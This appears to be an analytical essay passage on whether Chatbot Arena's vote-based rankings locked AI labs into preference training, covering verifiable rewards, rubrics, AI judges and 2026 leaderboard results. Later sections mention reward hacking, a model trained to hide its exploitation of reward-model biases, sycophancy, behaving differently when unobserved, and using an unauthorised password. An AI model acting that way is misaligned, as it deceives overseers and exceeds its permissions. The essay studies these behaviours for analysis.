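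A developer might also improve in a weak category without paying attention to its rivals. Raman and colleagues tested this by separating the old model's score from the best rival's. If developers responded simply to the gap between the two scores, both should matter about equally, and a rival 10 points stronger should predict a new model almost 5 points stronger. Instead, the new model was estimated to be 0.8 points weaker, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way, which is compatible with no response to rivals.

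This makes the catch-up figure much weaker evidence that developers train toward the ranking. Developers could produce the same figure by fixing their models' worst weaknesses, which they would learn about from customers and their own tests even if Arena did not exist. Ordinary variation could also produce it, since a model that is unusually poor at mathematics by its developer's standards will often have a successor closer to those standards.

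The gaps at the top have clearly narrowed. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over lower-ranked models shrank as follows, averaged across the eight categories:

| Leader's margin over | Reduction |
|---|---|
| The 10th model | 53% |
| The 20th model | 61% |
| The 50th model | 66% |

Some of this would happen on any growing leaderboard, because ranking 50th among 400 models is harder than ranking 50th among 100. Companies also enter several models each. But the number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4, so more companies have reached the top group.

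Raman and colleagues show that diminishing returns can produce such convergence. A leading developer finds further progress increasingly difficult, while one that lags behind still has easier improvements available. Shared knowledge would have the same effect, since developers can read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. Whatever the cause, the narrowing makes the race that Chen and colleagues describe more likely, because overtaking takes less effort when scores are close.

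A crowded top group does not always benefit users, either. Donahue and Raghavan give the example of two models worth 5 and 1 to a user. If the weaker one improves to 4, the user mistakes it for the better one 27% of the time instead of 2%, and the average value of the chosen answers falls from about 4.9 to 4.7.

The researchers also compared Arena scores with usage on OpenRouter, which Karpathy had suggested watching. Models within 150 points of the leader accounted for 70% of the text processed there. This suggests that a model needs a score fairly close to the leader's to attract much use, but 150 points is more than three times the gap between the first and 30th models in November 2026. Usage also became less concentrated. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers, a measure that gives more weight to those with a larger share, rose 2.7-fold.

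Usage on OpenRouter did not concentrate on whichever model ranked first, which counts against the idea that first place attracts most customers or that one step up the ranking brings many users. The evidence is limited because OpenRouter serves only part of the market, and the researchers could match only 71% of its traffic to models on Arena. The main reward for coming first may be publicity and investment, which these data do not measure.

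### Different strengths, possibly the same training

Raman and colleagues compared developers' relative strengths by taking each developer's best model and adjusting its scores for the developer's average overall strength and the average for each category. Google's and Meta's models were comparatively good at creative writing and long conversations but weaker at programming and mathematics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did better at following instructions and handling long requests.

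Some of these strengths and weaknesses lasted. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer stayed on the same side of the average in every quarter. For example, Cohere was always relatively strong in creative writing, and Anthropic was always relatively weak in English. These differences first grew and later shrank, so the developers' profiles have become somewhat less distinct but still differ.

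The researchers also report little sign of a profile common to all developers, but their method could hardly have found one, because subtracting each category's average removes whatever the developers have in common. If every laboratory had shifted its effort from mathematics to creative writing at the same time, the subtraction would have removed the shift. The remaining profiles must also balance out across developers, so on average they will look unrelated even if most companies do much the same thing. The lasting differences between particular companies are better evidence, since the subtraction doesn't produce them.

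Raman and colleagues do not claim that Arena caused any of these patterns. Competition and model development changed together, and there is no comparable industry without a leaderboard. Their theory also applies to developers who are not aiming at a particular ranking, because a company that wants customers to prefer its chatbot has much the same incentive.

The data also don't show how laboratories raised their scores, which matters most to the entrenchment claim. Visitors' votes determine the scores in all eight categories, including mathematics and programming. Two laboratories that rely on the same preference training can have different profiles because one has better programming data and the other has more conversations. A laboratory that improved its programming score through verifiable rewards would look the same in these records as one that trained its model to write code that voters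 liked.

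## Whether other training methods were neglected, 2024–2026

The last step in the entrenchment claim is that developers who pursue votes neglect methods that do not win votes. Several laboratories have published their training recipes, which allow a more direct test of this step than Arena's records do. The test depends on what would keep a company using one method when another might serve it better.

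### How a method can lock in

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the classic account of lock-in in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). A technology has increasing returns if each adoption makes it more useful to the next adopter, for instance because earlier users have found its faults. When two such technologies compete, an early lead can become permanent, even if the other technology would have been better after the same amount of development.

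In an invented example, the first project to use preference training yields a benefit of 10, and each later project that uses it yields 1 more than the one before. The first project to use an alternative method yields only 4, but each later one yields 3 more than the one before.

| Earlier projects with the same method | 0 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of preference training | 10 | 13 | 19 |
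| Payoff of the alternative | 4 | 13 | 31 |

If every laboratory considers only its next project, they all choose preference training. The tenth project then yields 19, when the alternative could have yielded 31. But a laboratory that plans ten projects would get a total of 145 from preference training and 175 from the alternative, so it has a reason to accept the alternative's poor start. Arthur's basic model leaves out such investors. Lock-in is therefore more likely among many small research groups than among a few rich companies that can fund years of development.

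Preference training also becomes harder to abandon over time. If other laboratories had already completed 20 projects with it and shared what they learned, a newcomer would have to plan more than 27 projects for the alternative to be the better choice.

Tools and tests can have the same effect. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, and that suitable chips for neural networks took decades to arrive. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) found that machine-learning researchers increasingly concentrated on a few shared datasets. A method that does badly on the usual tests may then get little attention, whatever its other merits.

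Preference training had several advantages by 2024. Laboratories had years of experience with it, software built for it, and contracts with companies that supplied human comparisons. Academics could publish a new variant of DPO by reporting its win rate on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard.

Some advantages of preference-based training tied developers to it less than they appear to. Companies have to keep paying for human comparisons, so a company that needs fewer of them saves money. Much of the software also works with other rewards. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training with verifiable rewards keeps the objective used in RLHF and can use the same algorithm, PPO, but replaces the reward model. Laboratories that had built systems for preference training were therefore well equipped to try verifiable rewards, the main alternative.

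Shared benchmarks probably had more influence, especially on academics. But researchers working on reasoning had their own well-known tests in mathematics and programming, and could build their reputations without any votes on Chatbot Arena.

### Rewards from automatic checks

A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks, for example, whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct or code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, notes that such a program always gives the same answer the same score, almost instantly and at almost no cost. Engineers also know exactly what they are rewarding, which they do not with a learned reward model.

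One common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

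The adjustment depends on

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, because training strengthens whatever reasoning led to the correct answers.

*Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a new final stage of post-training. Before this stage, the researchers trained the models to imitate good answers and then used preference tuning, in which they compared the models' outputs with those of other models.

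Two months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1. It trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, rewarding correct answers and the required format. The model's success rate on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the model developed its reasoning habits during training, without programmers specifying them. For the finished R1, DeepSeek still used reward models of human preference for general requests in a late stage of training.

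The *Wall Street Journal* called Arena the industry's obsession in December 2024, between the releases of Tülu 3 and R1. This timing fits poorly with the entrenchment claim, because if the leaderboard's prestige had crowded out other methods, the effect should have been strongest then.

One reason laboratories did not adopt training with automatic checks sooner was technical. GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 1% of the time, only 8% of eight-answer groups contain a correct answer, compared with 90% at a success rate of 25%. This kind of training becomes much more efficient once the starting model is good enough, and earlier models often were not. Critics could still argue that automatic checks were an obvious idea and that laboratories would have developed them sooner if they had been less occupied with pleasing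 voters, and nobody can rule this out.

The method then spread quickly. *K2-Think* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained in only two stages, imitation and reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 prompts with checkable answers. The prompts cover mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. The model's developers say that rewarding correctness directly avoids some of the cost and complexity of RLHF.

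*Agentic Large Language Models* goes further and calls verifiable rewards an improvement over RLHF that makes human feedback unnecessary. This is true only where a program can check the output. No program can establish whether a condolence letter is tactful. *What Broke & Why* says that open-ended helpfulness mostly still needs a learned reward, and it advises making tasks verifiable whenever possible.

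### Written criteria and AI judges

For tasks without a single correct answer, many developers now use rubrics, which list the criteria for a good answer to a particular request. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that an AI judge assesses each criterion and the training system combines the results into one reward.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an AI model writes the rubric from a question and a reference answer. It sorts the criteria into four categories and gives each a weight. For someone who asks whether they can take ibuprofen with a blood thinner, a rubric might look like this:

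| Category | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Warns that the combination increases the risk of bleeding | 5 |
| Important | Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | 3 |
| Pitfall | Does not claim that eating beforehand removes the risk | 2 |
| Optional | Is brief | 1 |

The criteria and weights are invented, but the categories come from the paper, which treats style as optional. A rambling answer that meets the other three criteria earns 10 of the 11 points. A short, reassuring answer that avoids the pitfall but gives no warning or advice earns 3, though an anxious visitor to Arena might well prefer it to the rambling one.

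*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a more thorough break with RLHF. DeepSeek uses programs and test cases to grade tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it has replaced conventional reward models with rubrics and an AI judge that reasons about each answer. The judge is the model being trained, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and to answer together. The company says it needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

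DeepSeek trains separate specialist models in this way for fields such as mathematics and programming, then merges more than ten of them into one. The combined model writes its own answers, and training shifts its probability for each next word toward the relevant specialist's.

For Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, the American company xAI wanted to improve style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. Because these are "non-verifiable reward signals", according to the announcement reproduced by OODA Loop, xAI used advanced reasoning models to judge the answers.

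The published recipes combine the sources of reward in different ways:

| Model | Preferences between answers | Automatic checks | Rubrics or AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, November 2024 | Middle stage | Final stage | Not a separate stage |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Late stage, for general requests | Main source for reasoning | Not a separate stage |
| K2-Think, September 2025 | None in its two stages | Second stage | None in its two stages |
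| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Not described | Not described | For style, personality, helpfulness and alignment |
| DeepSeek-V4, 2026 | A small set of human annotations | For tasks that are easy to check | For other tasks |

These recipes are good evidence that developers did not have to stay with classic RLHF and that some largely abandoned it, but they are not a representative sample of the industry. *Tulu 3* reports that companies often improve post-training without publishing their methods, and the companies that publish most may be the most willing to depart from common practice.

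A training method that no longer collects human preferences can still pass them on, because an AI judge has usually gone through preference training itself. If the judge gives higher scores to confident, polished answers, the next model will learn to write them. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) provides some evidence of this. The researchers had a model score answers against written criteria and also rank them, then weighted the criteria to best reproduce the rankings. For two of the three models tested, the resulting reward agreed with established reward models on helpfulness and harm about as often as those reward models agreed with one another.

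Two competent judges should often agree, so agreement does not show where a judgment came from. But the result makes it harder to assume that replacing human raters with written criteria always means moving away from what human raters like.

Like any other proxy, a rubric also lets a model earn points without improving. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The judge may wrongly decide that an answer meets a criterion, or the answer may meet every criterion and still be worse overall because the rubric omits something important. To find cases of the second kind, the researchers compared strong AI judges that used the rubric with strong judges that did not.

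The problem may be worse when the same network both writes and grades the answers, as in DeepSeek-V4, because if it gets a fact wrong when writing, it will probably get it wrong when grading too. DeepSeek calls the scoring highly robust.

### The cost of ignoring the text ranking

In 2026, laboratories' newest and most capable models often did not dominate Arena's text table, as they should have if laboratories had put Arena first. Mehr News reports that OpenAI's best model in mid-August, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 18th with 1482 points. Anthropic held four of the top six places. But GPT-5.6 Sol trailed the leader by only 26 points, so the leader should have won about 54% of the battles between them.

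OpenAI still had no model in the top ten for text in the week of 5–11 October, according to ITHome. Its GPT-6 Astra did much better when visitors judged working websites.

| Arena table, 5–11 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1st, 1525 points | Outside the top ten, which ended at 1494 |
| Website development | 9th, 1678 points | 2nd, 1786 points |
| Agents | 8th, 9.26% | 3rd, 13.09% |

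Astra leads Google's model by 108 points in website development, so it should win 65% of their matchups there. The text and website tables both depend on votes, so the contrast is not simply between votes and objective tests. A visitor who asks for a website can see whether its buttons work. A strong model has fewer chances to stand out on everyday questions.

OpenAI's older models show the same pattern. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from October 2025 ranked GPT-4.5 and the March version of ChatGPT-4o above every other OpenAI model, although GPT-5 had come out in August. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked that version of ChatGPT-4o 101st, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 108th and GPT-5 at 113th, both at their high reasoning settings. Their scores may differ by only a few points, but more than a year of work on reasoning had given OpenAI little or no advantage in this table over a chat model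 released before the GPT-4o update that the company withdrew.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ranked second in the text table in August and seventh in late November, when its 1503 points put it level with the much newer Claude Fable 5.2. ITHome reports that Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released at the end of May for agent programming and multi-step reasoning, entered the text table in 30th place with 1482 points. In the agent table, however, Fable 5.2 led with a net improvement of 27.44%, more than eight percentage points ahead of any other model, and Opus 4.6 was not in the top ten.

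These rankings support part of the critics' case, because text votes did little to reward abilities that developers had worked hard to improve. But Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing models whose main advances barely showed in the text table, which is difficult to explain if that table controlled their research. The rankings don't show what developers intended, so the two companies may also have tried to please voters and failed.

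DeepSeek's score gives some idea of what a company might lose by dropping conventional reward models. On 22 November, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 1458 points, 69 fewer than the leader, which should beat it in about 60% of battles. Some or all of that gap may come from DeepSeek's smaller resources or other choices rather than from dropping those reward models.

Grok 4.1 is the best counterexample. xAI credited the model's success to its work on style and personality. Analytics India Magazine's *Elon Musk’s Grok 4.1 Is the Best AI Model on LMArena Text* reports that the model's two versions took first and second place, with 1483 and 1465 points. It also came top in a test of emotional intelligence. A year later, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 ranked 60th in the text table, and Grok 4, released four months before Grok 4.1, ranked 160th. Both ranks come from the same table on the same day, so stronger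 competition cannot explain the gap between them.

Style may not explain all of that gap. xAI also said that Grok 4.1 made up facts a third as often as its earlier models, which should have won it votes too. xAI did not say in the announcement that it chose its training goals to climb the leaderboard.

Grok 4.1 also shows that a company can use the same training method for different goals. xAI shaped the model's personality with the large-scale reinforcement-learning system it had already used for Grok 4. The company had a powerful, general alternative to preference training and chose to use some of that system's capacity to make the model likeable.

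### What a voter cannot see

Developers were never likely to neglect verifiable rewards much, because training with them produces models that customers will pay for. Methods that make a model safer but not more useful lack this commercial support. Several of the qualities these methods are meant to produce also cannot be seen in a typical Arena battle, which ends after one exchange.

| Quality | A failure that a voter would miss |
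|---|---|
| Honesty under pressure | The model gives the right figure but abandons it when the user objects for the third time |
| Conduct when unobserved | The model follows the rules in what looks like a test and breaks them elsewhere |
| Respect for limits on authority | The model finishes the task by using a password that nobody gave it permission to use |

In debate, one proposed method, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that a person who could not find a mistake alone can recognise it once an opponent points it out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that saw only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Results may be quite different with human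 judges and real disputes, but the experiment shows how an honest debater can help a judge who sees very little. An Arena voter also chooses between two answers, but neither model can point out the other's errors.

Training on written principles is in wider use. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles. An AI judge then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices replace human ones in training for harmlessness. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes such AI feedback as an alternative to RLHF that has already worked for language models. The method still relies on comparing answers, but the developer can ask for qualities that voters would not notice or might dislike.

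Audits based on interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, look for what a model may be hiding. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested such audits at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit the known biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the network and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Arena's visitors can also only talk to the models, and they have far less time than the fourth team had.

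Models earn no direct credit for any of this work in a vote-based ranking, and they can rank lower because of it. The experiments on sycophancy suggest that a model that maintains an unwelcome truth may lose to one that gives in. This possible penalty does not show that developers neglected the work. Anthropic developed constitutional AI and audits models for hidden objectives, and its models held four of the first six places in the text table in August, so safety research was compatible with a high rank for at least that company.

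A laboratory may research other training methods and still give way to user preferences when the two conflict in a finished product. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and the company released the update anyway. Laboratories also do not publish what they spend on each method, so outsiders cannot tell whether debate or auditing would have received more money if there had been no rankings.

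### Whether preferences are the right target

Some researchers object to preference training for reasons that would apply even if every voter were careful. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) separates the problems that better practice could solve, such as unrepresentative raters, from those that call for other methods. The second group includes people's inability to reliably evaluate work that is too difficult for them, and the possibility that a model learns to mislead them. It also includes the inability of a single reward function to represent a society whose members disagree. Casper and colleagues recommend combining RLHF with other safeguards, rather than abandoning it, and disclosing how it was used, so that one method's failures do not go unnoticed.

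*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is more hopeful. It acknowledges that current methods often learn features that accompany good answers rather than the reasons people prefer them, but it argues that further research could make the method more robust and reduce the feedback it needs. The two positions differ mainly over tasks that humans cannot check. Even statistics that correct for careless raters can't supply knowledge that no rater has.

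*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether preferences are the right target for alignment. It argues that people form preferences from their values and reasons, sometimes on the spot, and may have no settled preference when important values conflict.

Someone choosing between caring for a sick parent and taking a job abroad may be unable to rank the two. If the options were exactly equal in value, a slightly higher salary should settle the matter, but it usually doesn't. A reward model has to give each option a number, so it treats the person as either preferring one or being indifferent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this simplification for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade quality against cost, but reject it for an assistant that helps someone over years and in many parts of life.

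People's preferences also adapt to what is available, including to oppressive or addictive surroundings, so a system that satisfies their current wishes may be serving preferences it helped to create. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes this its central objection. If satisfaction is the only measure, a system that respects people's agency looks the same as one that succeeds "by shaping what humans come to want". Arena cannot detect the difference because its visitors judge an answer within minutes of reading it.

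Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards of its social role. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, allows the user's values to develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm other people. They want everyone affected to negotiate these standards.

They also offer a partial defence of RLHF. Laboratories usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, truthful and harmless, not which answer they would enjoy. The raters' choices are then evidence about that standard, and a model trained on them learns something like the norms of an assistant, even if its developers describe this as matching human preferences.

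Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' defence of RLHF does not extend to Arena, where visitors follow no guidelines and may vote for any reason. A company that replaced trained raters with Arena votes would lose much of what they find acceptable in RLHF. But trained raters also bring their own tastes, including a liking for answers that agree with the user.

Defenders of voting can reply that someone has to write the standards. If a company writes the principles for its own model, a few employees decide what a good assistant is, whereas millions of people have voted on Arena. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would presumably answer that counting votes differs from negotiating, because a vote for the more pleasant of two answers doesn't express a view about how assistants should behave.

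They also trace the focus on preferences to economics and decision theory, which treated choices as evidence of what people value long before chatbots were trained. By 2000, researchers were inferring reward functions from human behaviour. Arena was built on the same idea and made it more visible.

### What keeps preference training in use

Laboratories have said little publicly about the leaderboard. Zuckerberg's remarks about Llama 4 remain the most direct, but they concern extra tuning, not a method that Meta gave up. xAI explained how it made Grok 4.1 more appealing but not how it would otherwise have used the computing time. No well-known account from an employee describes a laboratory dropping a promising method because it lowered its Arena scores. Companies have little reason to publish such an account, so its absence is only weak evidence that this never happened.

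Several other forces keep preference training in use, and each would tend to shape it differently.

| Influence | What it encourages | Would it remain without Arena? |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's prestige | Answers that impress strangers in one exchange, and special versions for launch day | No |
| Customers' demand | Answers that people find useful and pleasant in their own work | Yes |
| Product feedback | Behaviour that earns a thumbs-up or brings users back | Yes |
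| Convenience | Preference data wherever no cheap automatic check exists | Yes |

The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick shows how Arena's prestige drew developers toward preference-based training, and the GPT-4o update shows how product feedback did the same. DeepSeek built R1 around automatic checks, but even it returned to human preferences for general requests because they were convenient. Companies trained models on preferences in 2022 because they had no better way to reward a helpful answer to an open-ended question, and in 2026 rubrics were only beginning to provide one.

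In most models, the influence of Arena's voters overlaps with that of customers, because an answer that pleases a voter usually pleases a customer too. A change in Arena's rules offers a way to separate the two. When Arena made style control the default, long answers lost most of their advantage in the ranking, but customers had no reason to change their tastes that month. If a laboratory's new models became noticeably less wordy soon afterwards, while its instructions and the requests it received stayed the same, the leaderboard would be the likely cause. Researchers could check this by comparing public answers to a fixed set of prompts, and repeat the comparison if Arena ever makes its factuality ranking the default.
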